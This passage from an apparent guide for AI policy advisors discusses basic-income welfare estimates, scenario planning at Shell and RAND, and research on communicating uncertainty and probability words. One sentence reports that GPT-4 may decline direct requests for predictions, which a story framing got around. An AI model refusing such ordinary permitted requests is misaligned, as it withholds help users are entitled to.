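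Daruich and Fernández then changed these assumptions one at a time. The table shows the effect on average welfare, where a loss of 6% is as bad as having 6% less to spend throughout life.

| Version of the model | Adults when the scheme starts | People born in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on earnings | −6% | −22% |
| The same, but children's skills don't respond | Similar loss | About half the loss |
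| The same, but investment and interest rates don't respond | Gain | −4.2% |
| The same, but neither skills nor investment responds | Slightly larger gain | −0.8% |
| Tax on consumption | Gain | Gain |

The net effect on people who are already adults could be positive or negative, depending on whether investment falls when Americans save less. Investment might not fall if foreign savers made up the difference, a possibility few users would think of. An earlier draft by Daruich and Fernández found gains for older adults, so even small revisions to a model can change who benefits.

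The choice of tax matters just as much. Awal used a different model to test a payment of $10,000 a year. Welfare fell by 6.2% when an income tax funded the payment and rose when a consumption tax did. A consumption tax discourages saving less. But Daruich and Fernández attribute the gain in their model to the switch from taxing work to taxing consumption, which a country could make without a basic income.

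The estimated effect of a universal basic income also depends on how the government pays for it. *Universal Basic Income Could Grow the U.S. Economy by an Extra 12.5%* (Morris, 2017) reports on a model from the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute in which $1,000 a month, funded by government borrowing, added 12.56% to growth over eight years. When household taxes paid for the scheme instead, the institute's basic model showed no effect on the economy. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Options for Universal Basic Income* compared three ways of paying for a $1.5 trillion scheme and also found significantly different effects on the economy and on households.

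Other models differ on who would benefit. *A quantitative evaluation of universal basic income* (Li, Conesa and Li, 2023) found that every version made a huge majority of existing households worse off. In *Negative income tax and universal basic income in the eyes of Aiyagari*, at least 70% of people would vote for a basic income. Luduvice found that a generous scheme with a consumption tax reduced output and employment but still raised welfare. The results change with the tax and the model, so the economist Gustavo Ventura goes too far when he says, in an article by Blei, that a basic income is "generically a bad idea" in such models.

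An advisor should also check that the scheme in a model is as large, relative to the economy, as the one the user is asking about. The payment in Daruich and Fernández's model cost 18% of GDP because they measured it against the economy of 2000. US incomes have grown a lot since then, and $1,000 a month would now cost about a tenth of GDP. Funding it would take lower taxes, which should do less damage.

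### Estimating the effect on employment

The advisor can now fill in the table for one outcome, the share of US adults in work after ten years. These numbers are judgements informed by the evidence, and don't come from any one study.

| Channel | Best estimate (points) | Standard deviation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with more money choose to work less | −2 | 1 | Strong for poorer adults, from trials |
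| Higher taxes make work pay less | −3 | 2 | Moderate, from tax studies and models |
| Recipients spend more, so local firms hire | +0.5 | 1 | Weak, mainly from Alaska |
| Lower saving reduces investment and wages | −0.5 | 1 | Weak, from models only |
| Missing channels | 0 | 3 | None |
| Total | −5 | 4 | |

The best estimate for the first channel is smaller than the 3.9 points in the OpenResearch trial because richer adults would pay more in extra tax than they received, so this channel wouldn't lead them to work less. The table has no separate line for people who find it easier to work because they can spend the cash on childcare or transport, since the trial results already include that effect.

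The total is 1.25 standard deviations below zero, so the chance that employment falls is about 89%. The effect has an 80% chance of being between a fall of 10 points and no change. Halving the allowance for missing channels raises the chance of a fall to 95%, and doubling it lowers the chance to 78%. "Employment would very probably fall" is therefore a safe summary, but the size of the fall is much less certain.

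None of the listed channels could easily reverse this verdict alone. To do so, higher taxes, for example, would have to *raise* employment by 2 points. A different scheme could change the result more. A payment of $300 a month would need much lower taxes, and the Alaskan evidence would be more relevant to it.

### How much more must a poor family's dollar count?

Lower employment doesn't settle whether the scheme does more harm than good, since its purpose is to help people with low incomes. The advisor can calculate the *break-even value weight*, the weight at which the gains and losses are equal:

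break-even weight = loss to those who pay ÷ gain to those who receive

Suppose the government moves $100 from a richer family to a poorer one. If the poorer family's other income falls by 29 cents for each dollar it receives, as in the OpenResearch trial, it ends up $71 better off. The richer family loses more than $100. As in the earlier tax example, a higher top tax rate brings in only 51 to 85 cents of each dollar it would raise if nobody reacted. To collect $100, the government therefore has to set a rate that would otherwise raise $118 to $196, which roughly measures the richer family's loss.

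The break-even weight is therefore between 118/71 = 1.7 and 196/71 = 2.8. Someone who thinks a dollar matters three times as much to the poorer family should favour the transfer, but not someone who counts every dollar equally. Many economists assume that a dollar's value falls in proportion to income, so that it is worth twice as much to a family with half the income. The households in the trial started with about $29,900 a year, so on that assumption the transfer is worthwhile if the family paying for it earns more than a threshold that lies between about $50,000 and $83,000.

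This calculation leaves out the value of the poorer family's extra free time. If that time is worth as much to them as the earnings they gave up, the break-even weight falls to between 1.2 and 2. But the calculation also leaves out lower investment and the effects on children, which count against the scheme. In Daruich and Fernández's main version, these losses are large enough that the scheme reduces average welfare, even though their measure already counts a dollar as worth more to a poor person. In a simulation for Spain by Lara and Oliver (2026), the gains and losses were much closer in size. A basic income with a flat tax reduced poverty and inequality, but the loss of income and work cancelled out the benefit.

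The same method works for gains and losses to different generations. Daruich and Fernández also simulated a slightly more progressive income tax, without a basic income. It raised the average welfare of current adults by 0.106% and lowered that of people born in the long run by 0.244%. If we compare one person from each group, the change is worthwhile only if the future person counts for less than 43% as much as the present one (0.106/0.244). Their basic income with a tax on earnings makes both groups worse off, so no weighting would make it worthwhile.

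A user may also want to compare a basic income with other ways of spending the money. *Mechanics of replacing benefits systems with a basic income*, a study from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, finds that a basic income that replaced existing benefits would fill gaps in coverage but would not be a cost-effective way to reduce poverty, because much of the money would go to people who aren't poor. The case for a basic income is therefore weaker when it is compared with a similar increase in benefits for poor families.

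### A model answer

An advisor doesn't need to show the whole table unless the user asks for it. A full answer to "Would a universal basic income do more good than harm in the US?" might be:

> It depends a lot on which tax pays for it. I'll assume $1,000 a month for every adult, on top of existing benefits, with higher income taxes, and look ten years ahead. Most poorer households would have more money. I'm about 90% sure fewer people would work, and my best guess is that the share of adults with jobs would fall by 5 percentage points, though it could be anywhere from 0 to 10. In a three-year US trial, people who got this much worked one to two hours a week less. The trial left out the taxes, which would probably discourage work further. If you count every dollar equally, this version would probably do more harm than good. To favour it, you'd have to think a dollar matters roughly two or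 three times as much to a poor family as to the richer family paying for it, or more if investment falls as much as some economists predict. A different tax could change my answer, because two economic simulations found losses with an income tax but gains with a tax on spending. I don't think anyone knows how the scheme would affect children's skills a generation from now.

Someone who asks in passing probably doesn't want four paragraphs. The shorter version should keep the verdict, the value weight and the assumption about tax, and drop most of the numbers:

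> It would help most poorer Americans, but fewer people would probably work, and taxes would have to rise a lot. If income taxes paid for it, I'd say it's worth it only if you'd be willing to take $2 or $3 from a well-off family to give a poor one $1. A different tax might work better. Do you have a particular plan in mind?

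## Do scenarios make such answers better?

The basic income estimate ended in a probability because trials and tax studies supplied many of the numbers. Nobody has comparable evidence on mass automation. In an essay for Chicago Booth, the economist Lars Peter Hansen writes that confident probabilities about the long run are "at best challenging and arguably contrived". A *scenario* is a coherent account of how a change would play out under stated conditions. An advisor can write one without knowing how likely the conditions are, if it can work out what would follow from them.

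### One policy, three conditions

Suppose a government plans a tax break for firms that replace workers with AI. A user asks whether this would leave people who live on wages richer or poorer in ten years. In this invented example, the tax break costs 20% of workers their jobs, and it lowers prices enough for each dollar to buy 10% more. Let *r* be what the displaced workers earn afterwards, on average, as a share of their old pay. Compared with a baseline of 1, the average worker's buying power is:

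(0.8 + 0.2*r*) × 1.1

| Condition | *r* | Net effect on workers' buying power |
|---|---|---|
| Most displaced workers find other decent work | 80% | Positive (+5.6%) |
| Few of them do | 25% | Negative (−6.5%) |
| Few of them do, but the government taxes profits and pays workers 10% of the old wage total | 25% | Positive (+4.5%) |

The channels interact. In the second row, wages fall by 15% and each dollar buys 10% more. Workers' purchasing power falls by 6.5%, not the 5% you get by adding the two changes, because the 10% gain applies only to their reduced wages.

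Without the payments, the tax break helps workers only if *r* is above about 55%. A user told this can look up what people earned after past waves of layoffs and judge whether *r* is likely to be that high.

### How Shell planned for an oil crisis

The best-known scenarios come from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how Shell's planners came to distrust forecasts because they worked well until the world changed, then failed when managers needed them most.

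The planners' early attempts failed too. In France, they combined two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's policy on oil, into four scenarios, but managers couldn't use them. An AI model's answer that gives only an optimistic case and a pessimistic case is about as useful as Shell's scenarios were in 1970.

The method that Wack's team developed afterwards had roughly four steps:

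1. Separate what is already settled from what is uncertain. After heavy rain on the upper Ganges, a flood downstream is only a matter of days. Similarly, everyone who will be over 65 in 2045 is already in their mid-forties or older, so an advisor can treat the number of future pensioners as nearly fixed.
2. Work out what each of the main actors would want. Shell's planners found that no oil exporter had both ample reserves and the capacity to spend much more money at home. The countries with the most oil therefore had good reason to leave it in the ground.
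3. Write a few scenarios, including one in which the managers' own expectations come true, and spell out what each would require.
4. Test existing plans against the scenarios. Shell also estimated how much it would regret preparing for a crisis that arrived 5 or 15 years late.

The third step produced what Wack's team called the "three miracles" scenario, in which oil stayed plentiful. It required large discoveries in every oil region at once, exporters willing to pump oil for more revenue than they could usefully spend, and no war or accident to interrupt supply. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of sufficient discoveries at 30% in each region. If there were three regions and their chances were independent, the chance of sufficient discoveries in all three would be under 3%.

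In September 1972, the planners showed senior managers a set of scenarios in which the oil supply was disrupted in 1975. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, so they had foreseen it but misjudged its timing, much as economists did with Brexit.

But this is weak evidence that scenarios improve decisions. Wack admits that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them. strategy+business notes that Shell still made some extremely costly failed investments in the 1970s and 1980s, and that most companies struggle to turn scenarios into decisions. We would also need to know how many other companies wrote scenarios and missed the crisis.

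### Running a policy through thousands of futures

Wack's 1972 set had six scenarios, which he later considered far too many for managers to absorb. A computer can run thousands and report only the pattern in the results. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes proposed doing this in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book from RAND, a US research institute. They wrote it for *deep uncertainty*, in which analysts don't know or the parties can't agree on how the system works, how likely different futures are, or how to value the outcomes.

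Their method, *robust decision making*, looks for a policy that does reasonably well across many futures, instead of the best policy for one forecast. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, set out four steps:

1. Agree with the people involved on the goals, the options and the uncertain factors.
2. Run a computer model of each option under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
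3. Find the combinations in which an option fails, and work out what they have in common.
4. Compare the options' trade-offs, redesign them to cope with the failures and repeat.

The tax break is simple enough to test this way by hand. If *r* takes the 11 values 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, and the gain from lower prices is 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%, there are 55 combinations. The tax break raises workers' buying power in 24 of them, or in 45 with the payments from taxed profits added. The other ten all combine low pay for displaced workers with small price cuts, so the next step is to look for a way to protect workers if firms keep their savings instead of cutting prices.

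It would be a mistake to tell the user that the plain tax break has a 24 in 55 (44%) chance of helping, because the share of successful runs depends on which runs the analyst chose. If the price gains ran up to 40% in the same steps, the tax break would help in 67 of 99 combinations (68%), even though nobody had learned anything new about the economy. Methods that look for bad cases need the same care. Hansen (2026), in *Beyond Risk*, calculates worst-case probabilities to find which source of uncertainty matters most, and warns that they are not meant to represent the policymaker's beliefs.

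RAND has applied the method to a net-effect question. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and Congress passed a law to compensate insurers for losses from very large attacks. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, Congress wanted to know whether it would cost taxpayers money or save it. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack.

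Lempert and colleagues ran the model thousands of times, varying that payment from 0% to 100% of uninsured losses along with 16 other uncertain factors. The payment and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses did most to separate the runs that showed savings from those that showed costs. Nobody could forecast the payment, but the official agencies had fixed it at zero. At almost any higher value, they would have reached the opposite conclusion.

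In a second case, a water agency in southern California had a long-term plan that missed its cost target in about 120 of 200 simulated futures. The plan failed when three things happened together: much less rain fell, less of it reached the region's underground reserves, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. When the researchers added a review every five years, with extra measures if a shortage was developing, failures fell to about 30. If a government can adjust a reform later, advising it to go ahead but check a specific condition in five years may be better than giving any verdict on a fixed plan.

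However, running a model thousands of times can't reveal a channel that the model leaves out. For their 2003 book, Lempert, Popper and Bankes asked a panel to invent surprises that broke with current trends, then tested their favoured policy against them. This helps only with surprises that somebody can imagine. The evidence that the method improves decisions comes mainly from the people who developed it. They report that their analysis influenced the insurance debate, and Congress did renew the law, but it might have done so anyway.

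### Why detailed stories seem too likely

Adding detail to a prediction makes it less likely to come true, because more things have to happen, but it often makes the prediction seem more likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%, even though a suspension with an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension with or without one.

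Tetlock, whose experts forecast so poorly, found a related problem with scenario exercises. According to Econlib (2006), he had experts judge the possible futures of Canada, including a breakup, and of the Japanese economy. At first, each expert's probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should when the outcomes cover every possibility and don't overlap. After the experts imagined various ways each future could come about, their probabilities for Canada added up to an average of 158%. They also raised their estimates for events that never happened.

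The exercise most distorted the judgments of the open-minded experts, otherwise the best forecasters, particularly on subjects they knew well. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, LeCompte adds that scenarios of change inflated the estimates more than scenarios in which things stayed the same. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, the experts who relied on one big theory tended to return to their original probabilities, while the open-minded experts tended to move towards the probabilities the scenarios suggested. LeCompte describes the evidence that accuracy fell as limited, so the evidence for inflated totals is stronger.

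This is a serious problem for net-effect questions because they nearly always concern a change. Models already predict "no effect" too rarely, and writing three vivid scenarios about a basic income may lead a model to predict a dramatic effect.

### What helps

Dividing every probability by the total makes them add up to 100% but doesn't undo the distortion. Suppose an expert starts with 70% for no major change, 20% for reform and 10% for break-up. After imagining reform and break-up in detail, the expert says 70%, 50% and 38%, which add up to 158%. Rescaling gives 44%, 32% and 24%. The chance of no major change has fallen from 70% to 44% without any new evidence.

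Combining several people's estimates seems to help more. In an experiment reported in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, analysts' estimates changed when the researchers split a possibility into parts. Training in a standard technique for weighing competing hypotheses didn't improve their accuracy. Making each analyst's probabilities consistent and then averaging across analysts cut the mean error by 61%, though much of that improvement may have come from the averaging.

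Training can also make scenario work useful. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to a course of about 45 minutes in either scenarios or probability, or to no training. The scenario course taught people to imagine more futures, but warned them against predicting too much change and against probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The probability course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

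In the first year, which covered 85 questions, people with scenario training forecast better than people with none, and those with probability training did better still. Averaging the Brier scores that Mellers and colleagues report for different periods and ways of working gives 0.36 for untrained forecasters, 0.34 for those with scenario training and 0.31 for those with probability training. (The worst possible score on their scale is 2, so these figures are about twice what they would be on the scale used so far.) Scenario training cut the error by about 5% and probability training by about 13%. The questions were about events a few months away, so the results may not carry over to the effects of reforms.

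These findings suggest that an AI advisor should write down its probabilities before it writes any stories, and describe "nothing much changes" in as much detail as the dramatic futures. If a story then leads it to change a probability, it should be able to name a fact it had overlooked. Shell's planners did this well with the three miracles, because they used the details to count what would have to go right.

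### Can language models write useful scenarios?

Asking a language model for a story sometimes changes its predictions. In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future When it Tells Stories Set in the Future About the Past*, Van Pham and Scott Cunningham (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about events in 2022, after the models' training data ended, such as the Oscar winners and the path of inflation. GPT-4 predicted several of these better when it wrote a story whose characters looked back on them than when it was asked directly. This may be because GPT-4 tends to decline direct requests for predictions, and the story format avoided that. Picking an Oscar winner also doesn't test whether a model's probabilities stay sensible after it has told a story.

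Other researchers have had models draw causal diagrams, which an advisor could use to see how the channels in a scenario connect. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Causal Loop Diagram Generation*, Ning-Yuan Liu and David Keith (2025) gave a model short descriptions based on textbook examples and compared its diagrams with experts' diagrams. With carefully designed prompts, the model's diagrams of simple systems were about as good as the experts'. But the descriptions already contained the causal claims, so the task tested whether the model could turn a theory into a diagram, not whether it could tell if the theory was true.

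Models can also search for policies. *LLM Economist* (2025), by Seth Karten and colleagues, describes a simulated society of up to 100 AI workers, with incomes and backgrounds based on US census data. Another AI proposed income tax rates, observed how the workers responded and tried again. In the simulation, the rates it found produced more total welfare than rates from a standard economic formula. This shows that the AI could search well, but real workers might respond to the same taxes quite differently.

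Models are known to be bad at judging how policies interact, which is most of what a scenario describes, and at naming their own cruxes, which an advisor needs to do to choose the conditions for each scenario. As with the channel table, the model can write several sets of scenarios from scratch and compare them. If the scenarios involve numbers, it should write a small program to run the combinations, as in the tax example, because arithmetic mistakes are easy to miss in a story.

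Researchers could test whether scenarios improve an AI's advice by randomly assigning users to receive a probability, a set of scenarios or both, and then comparing the quality of their decisions. They would need to measure the decisions themselves because, as Shell's managers showed, a polished scenario doesn't always lead to a good decision.

### Choosing between a probability and scenarios

Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, discuss their proposal to combine scenario planning with forecasting. Scenario planners think there are too many possible futures to do more than identify plausible ones, while forecasters think they can estimate the odds. They suggest writing scenarios for the distant future, then forecasting nearer events that would show which one is unfolding. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* describes a version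 from RAND and Metaculus, in which subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results work through five steps. It includes an AI-generated map of questions about how AI agents on people's computers will change the industry. The method prioritizes factors that are both important and uncertain, because forecasts of those are the most informative.

An advisor should give a probability alone when the question has a close precedent and a clear outcome, as with a modest minimum wage in a country similar to Germany. Scenarios would make that answer longer without improving it, and might make a dramatic outcome seem more likely than it is.

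Conditional scenarios alone are better when the advisor can say what would happen under each condition but has no sensible way to estimate how likely the conditions are. A reply to someone who asks whether mass automation would make workers richer could be:

> It depends mostly on whether people who lose their jobs find other decent work, and I don't think anyone can put a reliable probability on that 20 years ahead. If those people do find it, cheaper goods would probably leave most workers better off. If they don't, workers as a group would probably lose, and most of the gains would go to people who own shares. Taxing some of the profits and sharing out the revenue would help workers in either case, unless the tax was high enough to stop firms investing. One thing to watch is how much people who lose office jobs this year are earning two years from now.

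The advisor should give both the scenarios and an overall judgment when it can roughly estimate how likely the conditions are. Suppose the chance that displaced workers find decent work is between 30% and 70%, and that the tax break has a 90% chance of helping workers if they do and a 20% chance if they don't. The overall chance that it helps is then between 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41% and 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%. That range includes 50%, so the advisor should describe the two scenarios and say that it can't tell whether the tax break would help workers. If the 20% were 60% instead, the range would be 69% to 81%, and the advisor could say that the tax break would probably help workers without knowing which scenario would come true.

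## How do people respond to answers that admit uncertainty?

In experiments, people trusted a number with a range around it about as much as the number alone. They trusted it noticeably less when the writer only warned that it was uncertain. An AI advisor can therefore admit uncertainty about a net effect without losing much trust, as long as it says how uncertain the estimate is. But nearly all the experiments used official statistics, sports forecasts, quiz questions or medical facts, so the results may not apply to questions about net effects.

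### A range or a warning

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure for UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only the estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people, another also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third saw the estimate with a warning that it was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 for the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the warning.

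The table shows the average effects across all four experiments, in standard deviations, compared with giving the estimate alone:

| What readers saw with the estimate | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A warning without numbers | −0.55 | −0.21 |

In the third experiment, a news article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Despite the very wide range, readers trusted the number about as much as when it appeared alone. But when the article gave only the range, trust fell by about half a point on the seven-point scale. The earlier estimate for a US basic income, a 5-point fall in employment with a range from 0 to 10, is about as uncertain, so an advisor should give the 5-point estimate as well as the range.

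The fourth experiment used a contested topic, the number of people moving to the UK from the EU. People with negative attitudes towards immigration trusted the figures less overall, but including a range affected their trust no differently from anyone else's. The researchers also ran a test in a live BBC News article on unemployment, with 1,531 readers. Giving a range of 3.7% to 4.1% alongside the 3.9% rate had no significant effect on trust in the number or in the statisticians.

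Those figures all described the present or the past, but most net-effect questions are about the future. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) gave 2,309 UK adults either the current number of daily COVID-19 deaths or a forecast for the following week. The forecast was 591, with a range from 371 to 1,081. For both kinds of figure, the range had no significant effect on trust, while a warning without numbers lowered trust in the figure by about 0.25 standard deviations.

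In a larger survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries, the range did lower trust in the number, by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while the warning lowered it by 0.26. No way of expressing uncertainty increased trust in either survey. Developers should therefore make their models admit uncertainty because it is accurate, but should not expect users to trust the models more for it.

Readers also disagree in ways these averages don't show. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that ranges made a source seem honest and competent for 25% to 49% of participants, but dishonest or incompetent for 8% to 20%.

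### Do readers take in the range?

Some readers may keep their trust in a number because they pay little attention to the range. In the UK survey on COVID-19 deaths, people who saw a range rated the figure as no more uncertain than people who saw the figure alone did. Van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled a range and found no significant difference in how uncertain the number seemed. Readers without a background in the subject can't easily tell whether a range of 142,000 unemployed people is wide or narrow.

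Ranges can still affect what people expect. *The Effect of Inflation Uncertainty on Household Expectations and Spending* describes a randomised trial in which Canadian households received inflation figures with or without ranges. Adding the ranges didn't change households' average inflation expectations or their uncertainty, but it led them to assign more probability to inflation near the stated ranges.

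An advisor can help by explaining what the width means for the user's question. "Employment would fall by 0 to 10 points" leaves the reader to work out the implication, but the advisor can add "so it might hardly change, or as many as one worker in six might leave work". (About 60% of US adults have jobs, so a fall of 10 points would be one worker in six.)

### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

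Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons found that people dislike advisers who seem unsure of themselves, but don't mind uncertain advice. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), they ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice about an uncertain event, such as the result of a sports match. Participants rated advisers who said they were "not sure" lower than confident ones. They did not rate advisers lower for giving a range or a numerical probability, or for saying that one result was "more likely" than another.

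Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports one exception, in which participants disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably". This makes hedging harder for AI models, since "probably" is one of the most natural ways for them to do it.

In a follow-up of 12 studies with 17,615 people, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) gave participants a financial incentive to forecast well. Participants were generally more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when the adviser gave a confidence interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

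A range can make advice more persuasive whether or not the range is accurate, and models' ranges tend to be too narrow. If a model predicts a fall of 4 to 6 points when the evidence supports only a range of 0 to 10, the answer may gain credibility from looking careful, which would mislead the user more than giving no range.

Good probabilities can improve decisions. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, 2012), people decided whether to salt roads against ice. Those who were given the probability of freezing made better decisions than those given only a predicted temperature. They also lost less trust in the forecast when it turned out badly. A falsely confident policy advisor may seem more useful at first but likewise lose more trust if a reform disappoints.

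### When the adviser is an AI

In studies of AI, most researchers have asked whether users rely on the right answers and reject the wrong ones. By that standard, lower trust can be an improvement, because users may reject more of the wrong answers.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, in most cases with help from a fictional AI search engine that was sometimes wrong. When the AI's answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. Their own answers became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes, though they still accepted too many. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

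Research on human speakers also suggests that people find a claim less credible when it is phrased in the first person (*"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"*, 2024). An advisor can use this difference to separate evidence from its own judgement. It might write "In a three-year trial, recipients worked one to two hours a week less" for a measured result and "I think the taxes would reduce work further" for an inference, which deserves less weight.

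In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) tested how well people could judge the answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o gave to quiz questions. These models are now several generations old. When participants read the models' usual explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

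The researchers then reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. Participants' confidence came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Current models may answer more accurately and produce different explanations, but the effect of an explanation's length comes from how people read, so it probably persists.

Too much hedging can also make an AI less useful. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, Zhengtao Xu and colleagues (2025) had 156 people play the word game Codenames with an AI's help. People trusted the AI most, and played best, when it expressed medium uncertainty, rather than high or low. This is weak evidence for any particular amount of hedging, because each of the six groups had only about 26 people.

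In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues used a betting game to show that a few answers with badly misjudged confidence damaged users' trust, which then recovered very slowly. Players in a game soon find out whether the AI was right, but someone who asks about a basic income doesn't, because nobody observes the net effect. Their trust will depend on how the answer sounds, or on how well the AI has done at other things, such as fixing their code.

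### A trial of AI advice about inflation

The AI experiment closest to a policy question is about inflation. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly divided them into four groups:

| Group | Told the actual past inflation rate? | Talked to an AI about inflation? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No |
| Information | Yes | No |
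| Conversation | No | Yes, for up to five minutes |
| Both | Yes | Yes, for up to five minutes |

Participants then reported how they expected inflation to change, what they planned to spend and how they would invest a hypothetical windfall. This design lets researchers separate the effect of expecting higher inflation from the effect of receiving advice about it.

Participants mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back. The advice changed how their expectations affected their planned and actual spending. But the conversations did little to change how uncertain people were about inflation, how they explained it, or how well they understood economic concepts. Gorodnichenko and Heil suggest that households may know what will happen to prices but not what to do about it.

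A user could similarly leave a conversation about basic income with a new opinion on how to vote but no better idea of how the policy works. The trial doesn't show that this happens, because it didn't cover questions about a policy's net effect. Its participants also had little chance to learn economics in five minutes on a household budget, and someone who asks how a reform works might learn more.

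The advice to cut back may suit one household with a tight budget, but if millions of households followed it at once, shops would sell less and some workers might lose their jobs. An AI that answers one person at a time won't detect this general-equilibrium effect of its own advice.

Explaining how an economy works may have a more lasting effect. In a preliminary paper, McMahon, Rholes and Rickards (2026) report that teaching households about economic mechanisms brought their predictions closer to those of experts, even months later. An advisor should therefore explain the main mechanisms behind its estimate. If it estimates that higher taxes would reduce employment by 5 points, it could add that people would keep less of each extra hour's pay, so some would work less. Users could apply that explanation, unlike the estimate alone, to the next tax proposal they read about.

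An advisor should be careful not to make people more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In the Canadian trial, households that became more uncertain about inflation spent less over the following year. Vague warnings about a reform could also do harm if they lead people to put off decisions for no good reason.

### What do people think "likely" means?

In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the report, had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

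In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined earlier studies to estimate the average probability people assign to 115 expressions of uncertainty. The estimates were 66% for "likely", 85% for "very likely", 92% for "almost certain" and 63% for "I think". Many readers will therefore take "I think" to express real doubt, even if the writer added it only to be polite.

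A poorly chosen word can waste much of what a model knows. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a reform will raise employment, and that claims it makes with this confidence prove true 90% of the time. If it writes "likely" and the reader takes this to mean 66%, the reader's expected Brier score is:

0.9 × 0.1 + (0.66 − 0.9)² ≈ 0.15

The score would have been 0.09 if the reader had understood 90%, and 0.25 if the reader had known nothing and guessed 50%. The reader has lost more than a third of the benefit of the model's knowledge.

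Adding a second hedge can make this worse. Duan and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to average the probability words in a statement. On that basis, people would take "I think it's very likely" to mean about 74%, compared with 85% for "very likely" alone.

Two phrases can also suggest the same probability but lead to different decisions. In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun (1999) asked people whether a patient should try a migraine treatment. About nine in ten recommended it when there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third did when it was "quite uncertain" whether it would. People understood both phrases to mean a chance of roughly 30%. An advisor could therefore favour one side of a policy debate without misstating any probability, for example by writing that there is "some possibility"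 a basic income would improve health and that it is "quite uncertain" whether it would reduce employment.

### Do models use these words as people do?

Models seem to interpret probability words better than they use them. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Catarina Belem and colleagues asked ten models what other speakers meant by such words. Seven gave human-like answers, although whether the statement was true affected their interpretations more than it affected people's. Those models are now old, but the test shows that a model can predict how readers will interpret "likely".

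Duan and colleagues measured something different, which was how well the words in GPT-4o's answers predicted whether the answers were right. For each phrase, they found the probability that best fitted the model's accuracy on a set of science questions:

| Phrase | What people understand | Best fit to GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "very likely" | 85% | 36% |
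| "I think" | 63% | 71% |

A user who took GPT-4o's "very likely" at face value would have been badly misled. But the values in the right-hand column aren't reliable definitions of the phrases. The same method gave "likely" a value of zero, which is obviously not how the model used the word, and values for rare phrases may rest on very few answers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but Liu and Cohan's tests of newer models support the broader point, since the same phrase often went with different levels of confidence in different subjects.

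### The climate panel's fixed vocabulary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, tries to solve this problem by giving each phrase an official meaning. Its main terms are:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
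| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

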